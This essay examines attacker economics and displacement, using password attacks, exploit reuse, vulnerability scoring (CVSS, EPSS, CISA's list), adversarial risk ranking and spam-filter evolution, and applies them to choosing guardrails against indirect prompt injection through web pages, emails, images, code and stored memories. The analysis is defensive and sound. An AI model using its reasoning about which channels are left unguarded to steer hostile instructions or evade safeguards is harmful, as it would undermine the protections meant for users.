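In one survey, 20% of internet users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet far fewer than 20% have their accounts robbed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) set out to explain why.

Internet users vastly outnumber attackers, so most attackers try the same thing on huge numbers of people. To make a profit, they must earn more from the attempts that succeed than they spend on all of them. Security advice often assumes instead that an attacker studies one victim and finds that person's weakest point.

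Florêncio and Herley consider a bank account whose password is the name of the owner's dog. Suppose 1% of customers use such a password, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%.

chance of getting into an account = 1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 1,000,000

If the account holds $100, the attack earns a hundredth of a cent per person tried. The attack is also easy to copy, and if 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same few accounts and split the money, leaving each with a ten-thousandth of a cent per person tried. Looking up each dog's name costs more than that. The people with bad passwords escape because there are too few of them to make the attack worthwhile.

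An attacker could do better by identifying profitable victims in advance, but Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, shows that this is hard. If 1 person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

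This argument applies fairly well to indirect prompt injection. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page. If 1% of the page's visitors are AI assistants, 5% of those can make payments, and the instructions work on 2% of those, then only 1 visit in 100,000 produces any money, and the attacker can't tell in advance which one. Jailbreaks are different, because the attacker chooses the model and usually knows what the answer would be worth. Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers who want revenge or fame, or who target one particular victim.

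Some attacks go unused only because an easier one still works, and these should worry defenders more. Researchers found a way to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN, but Florêncio and Herley saw little need for thieves to bother with it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't have that protection. If American banks had added PINs, the attack might have become attractive. The dog's-name attack, however, would lose money even if every other attack disappeared. An unused channel is therefore reassuring only if attackers would still ignore it after their current method stopped working.

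### The attacker who avoids extra work

Allodi and colleagues propose a model of mass attackers, who go after any vulnerable computer they can reach. Such an attacker has an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and has to decide when to pay for a new one. Developing an exploit has a large one-time cost, but reusing it costs very little. Its value declines as people update their computers:

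computers still exposed = N × e^(−λt)

Here N is the number exposed at the start, λ is the rate at which people install the fix, and t is time. If 90% of a million computers get the fix within six months, the exploit still works on 100,000 of them. At that rate, it still works on 10,000 after a year.

The best time to introduce a new exploit is then

T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

where C is the cost of developing it, r is the revenue from each computer, M is the number of additional computers it can reach, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The formula holds when the expression in brackets is at least 1. A higher development cost lengthens the wait, while more revenue or more new victims shortens it. A second exploit for the same version of a program adds almost no new victims, so the model predicts that mass attackers will usually use only one per version.

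Allodi and colleagues tested this with data that Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers over up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's subtitle are about 2.3 million records of paired attacks, which show whether a later attack used the same vulnerability as an earlier one. There were only 1,573 distinct signatures.

Attackers replaced their exploits slowly. A second attack became more likely to target a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, put the life of an exploit at two years.

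These delays may have causes other than an aversion to work. Allodi and colleagues consider whether few people can write good exploits, or whether attackers struggle to find suppliers. They think the first explanation is hard to reconcile with the competitive underground markets where many people sell exploits. The data also can't identify individual attackers, and it includes only attacks that Symantec recognized and could link to a known vulnerability, so it would tend to miss the newest methods. The data dates from July 2013 or earlier, long before criminals had AI models to help them.

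A larger problem with applying the result to guardrails is that these attackers were not fully blocked. They kept using old exploits because many computers still lacked the fix, whereas a fix to the guardrail on a hosted AI model reaches every user at once. In the paper's own model, attackers switch once the old method stops being profitable. The 800-day figure is good evidence that they don't look for new methods while the old one works, but it doesn't measure how long they would take to switch after a complete block.

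The old jailbreak may still work on another company's model, though, or on one that the attacker runs privately, and using it there is easier than inventing a new jailbreak. An attacker who does this has changed channel but kept the familiar technique, so both views would be partly right.

Allodi and colleagues found one clear exception to the rule of one exploit per version. Attackers exploited two vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 at scale, although a second exploit should have added little. The exploit code for one was a rearrangement of the code for the other, with different variable names, so attackers could add the second exploit with almost no extra work.

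### When AI makes switching cheaper

If attackers keep to familiar methods because switching is expensive, they should switch more often when it becomes cheaper. Researchers who describe attackers as reluctant to switch concede this. Herley writes that if attacks cost nothing, defenders would again have to worry about every weakness. Allodi and colleagues treat an attacker who can use any vulnerability at will as the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing to develop.

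Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models make tailored attacks less expensive for criminals. Until now, a criminal could attack millions of people in the same crude way or put a lot of work into a few valuable targets. A model can tailor the attack to each victim. It can also search for flaws in programs with only a few thousand users, which were not worth a human expert's time. Mistakes matter less in these attacks than in most uses of AI, since a criminal whose model fails in 10% of cases loses only about 10% of the income.

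Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional search tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were real. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% real. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the language model $60 to $100, so the model was the better choice only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Some of the paper's other attacks were still too expensive to use widely.

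Those prices are from 2025, when models were also worse than human experts at finding vulnerabilities. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have since solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw. Attackers can increasingly buy work that once required a rare specialist.

But AI can make attacks cheaper without making attackers more likely to switch channels, because it makes the old methods cheaper too. If it takes $10 off the cost of every attempt in every channel, the most profitable channel stays the same and attackers make more attempts. Switching becomes more attractive when the one-time cost of learning a new channel falls. In the earlier example, learning to attack through email cost $200 and each attempt brought in an expected $40, so an attacker needed more than five attempts to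 come out ahead. If an AI model cut the learning cost to $20, one attempt would be enough.

Recent reports from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) mostly describe more of the same attacks, which so far fits the view that most attackers keep to familiar methods. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief executive warned in early November 2026 of an unprecedented rise in incidents. The warning was based on attackers using AI to find and exploit long-neglected vulnerabilities at scale, not on new kinds of attack. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

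One statistic suggests that attackers do change methods. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's article *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* cites Verizon's finding that in 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 20% a year earlier. Vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. This could be a shift between channels, and AI may have contributed. But the percentages don't show whether the same attackers changed methods, or whether better password protection pushed them to do so.

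Repeating the study by Allodi and colleagues with current data would be a better test. If attackers now replaced their exploits after 80 days instead of 800, switching would probably have become easier. Researchers would have to allow for faster patching, because an exploit that stops working sooner needs replacing sooner, however hard it is to replace. Martin reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. A rise in attacks on programs with few users would also suggest that switching has become easier. Carlini and colleagues predict such a rise, and making the old exploits easier to use would not cause it.

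Unskilled attackers are the most informative group to watch when studying guardrails. Professionals often switched channels before AI could help them, so an increase in their switching would be hard to interpret. If unskilled attackers who once quit after a block began appearing in other channels within days, and those with AI tools did so more often than those without, switching would very likely have become easier.

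## Ranking threats by frequency or by the attacker's likely response

A defender who can't guard every channel has to choose which ones to guard, usually before anyone knows how many attackers will switch. The defender can rank threats by how often they are observed or by what attackers would do once a defense is in place. The two rankings lead to similar choices if blocked attackers quit or keep trying the old method, but they can lead to very different ones if attackers move to another channel.

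### The case for following observed attacks

Frequency-based ranking is most developed in ordinary computer security, where organizations must decide which software vulnerabilities to fix first. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a security officer who receives a report of 3,000 vulnerabilities just before a deadline and has time to fix only the most critical. The typical organization can fix about 15% of its vulnerabilities, according to Dark Reading's *Why You Should Be Using CISA's Catalog of Exploited Vulns*.

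Many organizations choose which vulnerabilities to fix first by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each one from 0 to 10. In *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told federal agencies why this is a poor guide. Attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities rated critical were so complex that nobody had seen an attacker use them, and some of the most damaging attacks combined several lower-rated ones.

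CISA therefore set up a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. It adds a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, it has an official identification number, and it has a clear fix. The directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most of the vulnerabilities on the list and six months for older ones. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, less than 1% of all known vulnerabilities.

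Even among exploited vulnerabilities, a few account for much of the danger. Dark Reading treats a vulnerability as a significant risk if attackers try it against at least 1% of organizations. It reports that attackers exploit 2.5% of vulnerabilities and that 6% of those meet this threshold, or 0.15% of the total. An organization that can fix 15% of its vulnerabilities has a hundred times the capacity it needs to fix these, if it knows which ones they are.

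The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days, and it updates each estimate daily. Its inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age, mentions of it online and public attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) also lists records of attacks from sensors, intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers.

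Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* uses about 239,000 vulnerabilities to compare the March 2025 version of EPSS with a rule of fixing everything that CVSS rates 7 or higher.

| Rule | Vulnerabilities to fix | Exploited vulnerabilities that the rule covers | Fixes that address an exploited vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS, with a threshold that gives similar coverage | 6% | about the same | 47% |

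The severity rule requires fixing about 121,000 vulnerabilities, while EPSS requires fixing about 14,000 for roughly the same protection. Empirical Security develops EPSS and sells support for it, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the difference is large enough that EPSS would still require fewer fixes even if the company had exaggerated it considerably.

Security teams can rank attackers' methods as well as vulnerabilities. Many use ATT&CK, a catalog maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a detailed classification of attackers' goals and the techniques they use to reach them. A team can label each past incident with the techniques involved, count how often each technique appears, and work on the most common first. An AI company can do the same with the jailbreaks in its records.

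People who rank threats by frequency argue that observed attacks are better evidence than imagined ones. Researchers can demonstrate far more attacks than criminals will ever use, and a defender who tries to stop all of them will run out of money while the common ones continue.

### How well past attacks predict new ones

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) gave EPSS a harder test. For each newly published vulnerability, they reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores available 30 days after publication. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many of the vulnerabilities CISA added to its list over the next 180 days were in each group.

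| | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| In the top 5% by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| In the top 5% by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| In neither | 21 | 6 |

The CVSS results depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to vulnerabilities that shared a score of 9.8, and the researchers chose the earliest published first. No tie-breaking rule would have raised the CVSS count above 9, so EPSS clearly did better in 2025. In early 2026, the CVSS count could have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on the rule, which makes that comparison nearly worthless.

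EPSS still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities in both periods, a much less impressive result than Empirical Security's, probably mainly because the two teams asked different questions. Empirical Security asked which vulnerabilities attackers would exploit in the coming month, and attackers had presumably been exploiting many of those for years. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out everything already on CISA's list, so they asked which vulnerabilities attackers would take up next, which is also what a defender worried about displacement wants to know.

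EPSS was still useful for this question, catching 16 of 40, eight times what a random 5% would catch on average. The score can also rise before an official warning. One vulnerability published on December 19, 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week and 64% after a month, which was seven weeks before CISA listed it. The test used version 4 scores for both groups, and version 5, released in June 2026, may do better.

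CISA's list and EPSS are also less sensitive to frequency than they might seem. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that CISA's list is yes-or-no, with no ranking. A vulnerability that one spy agency used once gets the same kind of entry as one that criminals use every hour. The count of exploited vulnerabilities also varies by source. The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list with 4,599 entries, while EPSS's developers recorded activity against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month.

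### How a ranking can defeat itself

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted a method that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. It estimates the risk from each kind of attack as follows:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that a terrorist, unlike a reactor, might read the risk assessment and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking could avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work, and choose the one in the middle. The two attacks ranked most likely would then have a probability of zero.

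Conversely, an attacker who doesn't know what works might try whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Keeping the ranking secret would solve only part of the problem, because attackers can find out things the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker will choose the attack more likely to succeed, which seems to be B, so the defender seems to do best by concentrating on B.

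But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance it won't, and then the attacker tries A instead.

lives saved by defending only B = 60% × 900,000 = 540,000

lives saved by defending both = 60% × 800,000 + 40% × 30% × 800,000 = 576,000

Defending both is now better, although nothing the defender knows about A or B has changed.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization for such cases. The defender works out the range of things the attacker might know, calculates the expected loss in each case, and chooses the defense with the smallest worst loss. With their numbers, the expected deaths are:

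| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defending only B | Defending both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work, choosing A if both will | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending both is the robust choice because its worst result is 144,000 deaths instead of 342,000. If the attacker knows nothing, however, defending both results in 60,000 more deaths than the alternative.

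Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give an invented set of records in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both skilled and less skilled attackers. But A seems to work four times as often overall because the skilled attackers mostly use it. A is also slightly more common, so the defender strengthens the defenses against A. If this pushes the skilled attackers to B, a larger share of attacks will succeed than before. An AI company could make the same mistake by underestimating a jailbreak technique that rarely works in its records because mostly beginners have tried it.

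Supporters of the government's method suggested that intelligence analysts could account for what the terrorists know when estimating probabilities. Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless if the terrorists know something that the analysts don't. That seems right for the example with skilled and less skilled attackers, where careful analysts would confidently protect the wrong target. All these examples are invented, so they show that ranking by past attacks can backfire but not how often it does.

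### Filtering as a game

Spam researchers had by then designed a filter to account for the spammer's response. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which the filter's designer and the spammer take turns. In the simplest version, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added to disguise it. The spammer knew exactly how the filter worked. If a message would otherwise be caught, the spammer added the fewest innocent words that would get it through, or left it unchanged if adding them would lose more points than the message would gain.

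Dalvi and colleagues then designed a Bayesian filter that expected this. For each message, it also considered every other spam message that the spammer could have turned into it:

probability of seeing this message as spam = sum of the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would send in this form

A message with just enough innocent words to get past the old filter therefore became suspicious.

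The test of both filters used 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer added words to them and all 481 afterwards. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new one missed 164.

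These results are about as favorable to response-based defense as possible, because the new filter's designers knew the spammer's exact method and budget. Dalvi and colleagues considered it highly unrealistic to assume that opponents always play optimally. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about the filter, but showed how an attacker could learn enough about some filters to evade them.

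Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. The spammer used one set of innocent words until they became a sign of spam, then switched to others. Once the first set looked innocent again, the spammer went back to it. The results kept alternating between two levels, but the new filter beat the ordinary one in every round. The new filter would have had no defense against a spammer who sent a picture, because its designers had considered only changes to the words.

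A defender can anticipate a change of channel by modeling the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defense before choosing the best remaining attack. The defender predicts the attacker's reply to each possible defense, then chooses the defense whose predicted reply does the least harm. With this method, the company in the earlier file-theft example would have noticed, before it guarded web pages, that the attacker's move to emails could make its losses worse.

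Real attackers don't see the whole defense. In the model that Jiang and colleagues propose, the attacker probes a computer network to learn what the defender has fixed, while the defender estimates how far the attack has progressed and keeps revising the order of fixes. The defender starts from a ratio of risk to cost:

priority = value of the system × share of its value lost × likelihood of exploitation / cost of the fix

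If a system is worth $1 million, an attack would destroy 30% of its value, the likelihood of exploitation is 10%, and the fix costs $5,000, the priority is 6. The likelihood comes from predictive models such as EPSS, so even this game starts from observed attacks and then accounts for the attacker's reaction.

### Four channels and two guardrails

Suppose an AI company's assistant faces 1,000 indirect prompt injection attempts a week through four channels. Attempts succeed 50% of the time in an unguarded channel and 5% in a guarded one. Each success does 1 unit of harm, or 5 if the instructions were hidden in software code, because the assistant may run the code.

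| Channel | Attempts | Harm without a guardrail | Harm with a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 700 | 350 | 35 |
| Emails | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| Images | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| Code | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 54 |

The company can afford two guardrails. Ranking by frequency puts them on web pages and emails, which reduces the harm from 540 to 135 if no attackers switch channels. Guarding web pages and code instead would leave it at 180.

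Let s be the share of attempts displaced when web pages and emails are guarded, and suppose all of those attempts move to code. Each one used to do 0.05 units of harm on average and now does 2.5, an increase of 2.45. The guarded channels have 900 attempts, so displacement adds 900 × 2.45 × s = 2,205s units of harm.

harm with web pages and emails guarded = 135 + 2,205s

With web pages and code guarded, attackers can move their attempts only to emails or images, where each attempt does 0.5 units of harm. That adds 0.45 units for each of the 700 attempts from web pages and 0.25 units for each of the 20 from code, for a total of 320 units.

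harm with web pages and code guarded = 180 + 320s

| Displaced share | Web pages and emails guarded | Web pages and code guarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 135 | 180 |
| 10% | 356 | 212 |
| 25% | 686 | 260 |
| 50% | 1,238 | 340 |
| 100% | 2,340 | 500 |

Guarding code is the better choice once more than 2.4% of blocked attempts move to another channel. If more than 18% move, guarding the two most common channels is worse than having no guardrails. Guarding web pages and code helps even if every blocked attempt moves.

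The company would have made the same mistake if it had weighted each channel by its current harm. Web pages account for 350 units of harm, emails for 100 and code for only 50, so emails would still have received the second guardrail. The danger comes from attempts that now go through other channels but would move to code once those channels are guarded.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them.

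| Change to the example | Displaced share above which guarding code beats guarding emails |
|---|---|
| No change | 2.4% |
| With emails guarded, blocked attackers move to images instead of code | 53% |
| A success through code does 1 unit of harm, like the others | None (the choices tie at 100%) |
| Attackers who are new to code succeed only 5% of the time there | None |

The last row may be the most realistic. Only 20 attempts a week go through code, and specialists may be making them. Their 50% success rate is weak evidence of how well the 900 others would do, just as the skilled attackers in Brown and Cox's example made attack A look easier than it was. If newcomers succeed only 5% of the time, guarding web pages and emails is better no matter what share of attackers is displaced. But newcomers' success rates could rise quickly if a specialist published a working method.

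### Where each ranking fails

Whether attackers react to a defense depends partly on how many of their targets it protects. If a hospital fixes one vulnerability, criminals will keep using it against everyone else. The hospital can safely follow CISA's list because its fix will barely change the global pattern of attacks. An AI company's guardrail affects everyone who attacks its hosted model, so the company should expect its choices to change how they attack. Attackers would also change their methods if most of the world's organizations followed CISA's list closely.

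Ranking by observed attacks also works only after someone has been attacked. According to CISA, attackers used 42% of exploited vulnerabilities on the day they became public and 75% within 28 days. CISA aims to update its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of learning about an attack, but that doesn't help the first victims. The delay does more harm if a defense pushes many attackers to the same new channel at once, because the old counts will then be most misleading when the defender needs them.

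EPSS also doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do, so security officers have to judge that separately. In another example from CMS, an officer sees that a vulnerability with a CVSS rating of 7.4 has a 1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days and feels confident enough to accept the risk. That is sensible if an attack would be a nuisance. But 1% a month is about 11% a year, and if an attack would shut down a hospital, the officer should probably find the money for the fix.

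Ranking threats by the attacker's likely response has the opposite weakness, because a defender can always imagine a worse attack. Suppose the AI company worries about a fifth channel, the assistant's stored memories. Nobody has attacked it, but a successful attack might do 100 units of harm. If the company planned only for the worst possible attack, it would guard stored memories and code. Web pages and emails would remain unguarded, so attackers would have no reason to switch channels, and the weekly harm would be 495 units. Guarding the two most common channels instead would have reduced it to 135. Attackers exploit only a tiny fraction of known software vulnerabilities, so there is a serious risk of wasting defenses on attacks that never come.

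Response-based ranking also requires estimates of harm, of the resources attackers need to switch channels, and of how well they would do in a channel they have never used. Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts predicting political and military events did slightly worse than random guessing. They use this finding to criticize the government's formula, but it is an equal problem for anyone who has to predict what blocked attackers will do next. Robust optimization makes the estimates easier by replacing exact probabilities with ranges. Someone still has to decide which attacks to include, and including attacks that involve stored memories can change the whole plan.

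The estimates don't always have to be precise. Brown and Cox note that better information has no value if it can't change the decision. In the four-channel example, the company doesn't need to know whether the displaced share is 10% or 50%, because guarding code is the right choice either way. At a displaced share of 10%, it also doesn't need to know exactly how harmful an attack through code is, as long as it does at least 2.4 times as much harm as other attacks. The company should spend its research budget on finding out how well newcomers would do at attacking through code, because that could reverse the decision.

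### Combining the two rankings

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its 2021 directive with a mixed rule, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix's release and the first attacks. Agencies now consider whether a system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (2026) reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities.

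According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the shortest patching deadline is three days, for a listed vulnerability in a publicly exposed system if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. An unlisted vulnerability also gets priority if the system is exposed and attackers can both automate the attack and gain total control. Less urgent vulnerabilities have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, and agencies can leave some until the next major upgrade.

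The rule comes closer to response-based ranking in how it treats unlisted vulnerabilities. If an attack is easy to automate, attackers can switch to it with little effort, and many could do so within days. CISA only has to recognize that they could and that the damage would be severe, without predicting whether they will. A vulnerability that is hard to exploit and unknown to attackers can wait, so imagined threats don't use up the budget.

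Agencies need more information to apply the new rule than the old one. The security company VulnCheck found that CISA's program had assessed automation and impact for only 45.8% of vulnerabilities, leaving agencies to assess the rest. The law firm Wiley Rein warned in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the facts may be hard to verify, and called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the deadlines in every case, so there is no record yet of how well the rule works.

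An AI company could follow a similar rule by putting its first guardrail on the most common channel and its second on the channel where blocked attackers would do the most harm, provided they could realistically move there. In the four-channel example, it would guard web pages and code. This adds 45 units of harm a week if attackers don't switch channels, but it protects against much larger losses if they do.

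The company could instead guard web pages and emails, watch for attacks through code, and move a guardrail to code if those attacks increase. This saves the 45 units a week until attackers switch channels. But if half of the blocked attempts then moved to code, the company would suffer about 900 more units of harm a week than if it had guarded code from the start, so a one-week delay would cancel 20 weeks of savings. If the company needed three weeks, roughly as long as Anthropic took to respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak, it would lose more than a year's savings. Waiting is therefore a good plan only if displacement is unlikely or the company can react within days. It also requires accurate counts of attacks through code, which no guardrail would be there to detect.

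The company could also make the worst channel less dangerous. Brown and Cox recommend putting less effort into guessing where terrorists will strike and more into helping power grids and other vital systems keep working after an attack. The equivalent for an AI assistant is to limit what it can do, for example by requiring a person's approval before it runs unfamiliar code. If that reduced the harm of a successful attack through code from 5 units to 1, guarding web pages and emails would leave 95 units of harm a week with no displacement and 500 with complete displacement. The company could then use attack counts to choose which channels to guard, with little risk that displacement would make things worse, though its users would get more requests for approval.

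## What spammers did after each new filter release

The choice between the two rankings depends largely on how many blocked attackers move, and the longest record of such moves comes from spam. SpamAssassin's developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, and other people collected spam during the same period. Researchers can therefore run any version on messages from before and after its release to see which techniques spammers dropped, kept or went back to. Nearly all of these techniques were used in one channel, ordinary email, so the record shows changes of technique better than changes of channel.

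### Extinct, coexisting and complex techniques

Calton Pu and Steve Webb of Georgia Tech introduced the method in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). The messages they studied came from SpamArchive, a public collection. It contained more than 1.4 million messages from November 2002 to January 2006, according to *Introducing the Webb Spam Corpus* (Webb, Caverlee and Pu, 2006).

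Pu and Webb ran the messages through SpamAssassin and recorded which rules each one matched. A rule's matches show how common a technique is. For every month, they calculated:

share of a technique = spam messages that match its rule / all spam messages that month

If a rule matches 2,000 of 40,000 messages in March and 500 of 50,000 in December, the technique's share has fallen from 5% to 1%. Pu and Webb sorted the curves of these shares over time into three groups. They called a technique extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, coexisting if spammers were still using it steadily at the end of the study even though the filter could detect it, and complex if its share swung up and down or its curve combined several patterns.

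*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated the study with 169,274 messages received in South Africa between July 2003 and August 2007.

| | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages a month | 38,889 | 3,385 |
| Extinct | 236 rules (48%) | 316 rules (51%) |
| Coexisting | 64 rules (13%) | 197 rules (31%) |
| Complex | 195 rules (39%) | 111 rules (18%) |

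In both studies, about half of the techniques became extinct, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies used different data, filter rules and criteria. Irwin and Friedman's messages came from one private mail server and from a service for about 3,000 school users, whose mail had already passed through another filter. SpamArchive's sources were far more varied. Irwin and Friedman also used a newer series of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the older series' 795 rules. Because Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, Irwin and Friedman had to write their own.

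Under those criteria, a rule that matched nothing in the final month could not count as coexisting, and a technique that had hardly ever appeared could count as extinct. If 1 in 5,000 spam messages uses a technique, the chance that a month's collection contains no examples is about 50% with 3,385 messages but well under 1% with 38,889. A small collection can therefore make rare techniques look extinct. But a technique that fell steadily from 5% of spam to 0.1% would count as coexisting if it appeared every month, so the 51% is not a good estimate of how many techniques the filters drove out.

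Shares can also mislead when the total changes. If the number of spam messages quadruples, a technique that falls from 20% to 5% of them still appears in as many messages as before.

Some features of spam last because spammers can't do without them. Webb and colleagues found that in all but one month over three years, 85% to 95% of SpamArchive messages contained a web link. Filters can check links against lists of known spam sites, but spammers who sell through a website still need a way to get people there.

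### Six filters and twelve years of spam

Pu and Webb used a single version of SpamAssassin, so they could not see how use of a technique changed when the filter began to detect it. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) compared six releases, which they dated from 2002 to 2009. They ran each one on 2.2 million messages from 1998 to early 2010, taken from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter collects through trap addresses that receive no ordinary mail. Guerra and colleagues say Pu and Webb used the same collection, but Pu and Webb used a different one with a similar name. Guerra and colleagues could not recover the old blocklists, so they turned off blocklists and other checks that rely on outside information. The study therefore tests only the rules for a message's own contents and headers.

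Those rules changed a great deal between releases. The 2004 release dropped 315 of its predecessor's 591 rules and added 187 new ones.

Guerra and colleagues compared each technique's share of spam before and after the filter release that added a rule against it. Most techniques declined, but a few grew.

| Technique | Release | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message ID imitating Microsoft Outlook | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
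| Message ID with a telltale string of zeros | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
| Message written only in HTML, the format of web pages | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer that gives four numbers as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Guerra and colleagues count HTML-only messages as extinct, but they use the word loosely, since these messages still made up 18% of spam. Illegal characters in the subject line became less common at first, then more common, and declined again only after 2008. Pu and Webb had also found that spammers kept using these characters.

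The two rules about computer names probably began matching more spam because spammers were sending more of their mail through botnets of infected home computers. A spammer can change a forged message ID by editing one line of a program, but hiding the signs of a home connection is harder. Going back to ordinary servers would have meant giving up a very cheap way to send mail. So a technique can spread even after filters detect it, if spammers value its other benefits more than evading that rule.

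Guerra and colleagues also checked which release matched the most rules on each message. Release 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 65% of spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of spam from 2007, the year it came out. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. Guerra and colleagues concluded that developers write rules for spam they have already seen, and that spammers start changing their methods as soon as the new rules appear.

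### Spam from several generations

Many spammers did not change their methods. In 2010, the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, and older releases matched the rest better. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old mailing software, did not know the newer tricks, or still believed the old ones worked.

They also sorted the messages into four groups, according to which releases would have identified them as spam.

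| Group | Share of messages | Caught by the 2002, 2003 and 2004 releases | 2005 release | 2007 release | 2009 release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic spam | 41% | 57% to 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Spam that the last two releases catch | 36% | 2% to 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that only the last release catches | 12% | 1% to 20% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam that is hard for every release | 11% | 2% to 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

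Guerra and colleagues describe classic spam as messages that mention pills and similar products without disguising the words. It was the most common kind until 2004 and still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the study, though the 2002 filter release already caught more than half of it.

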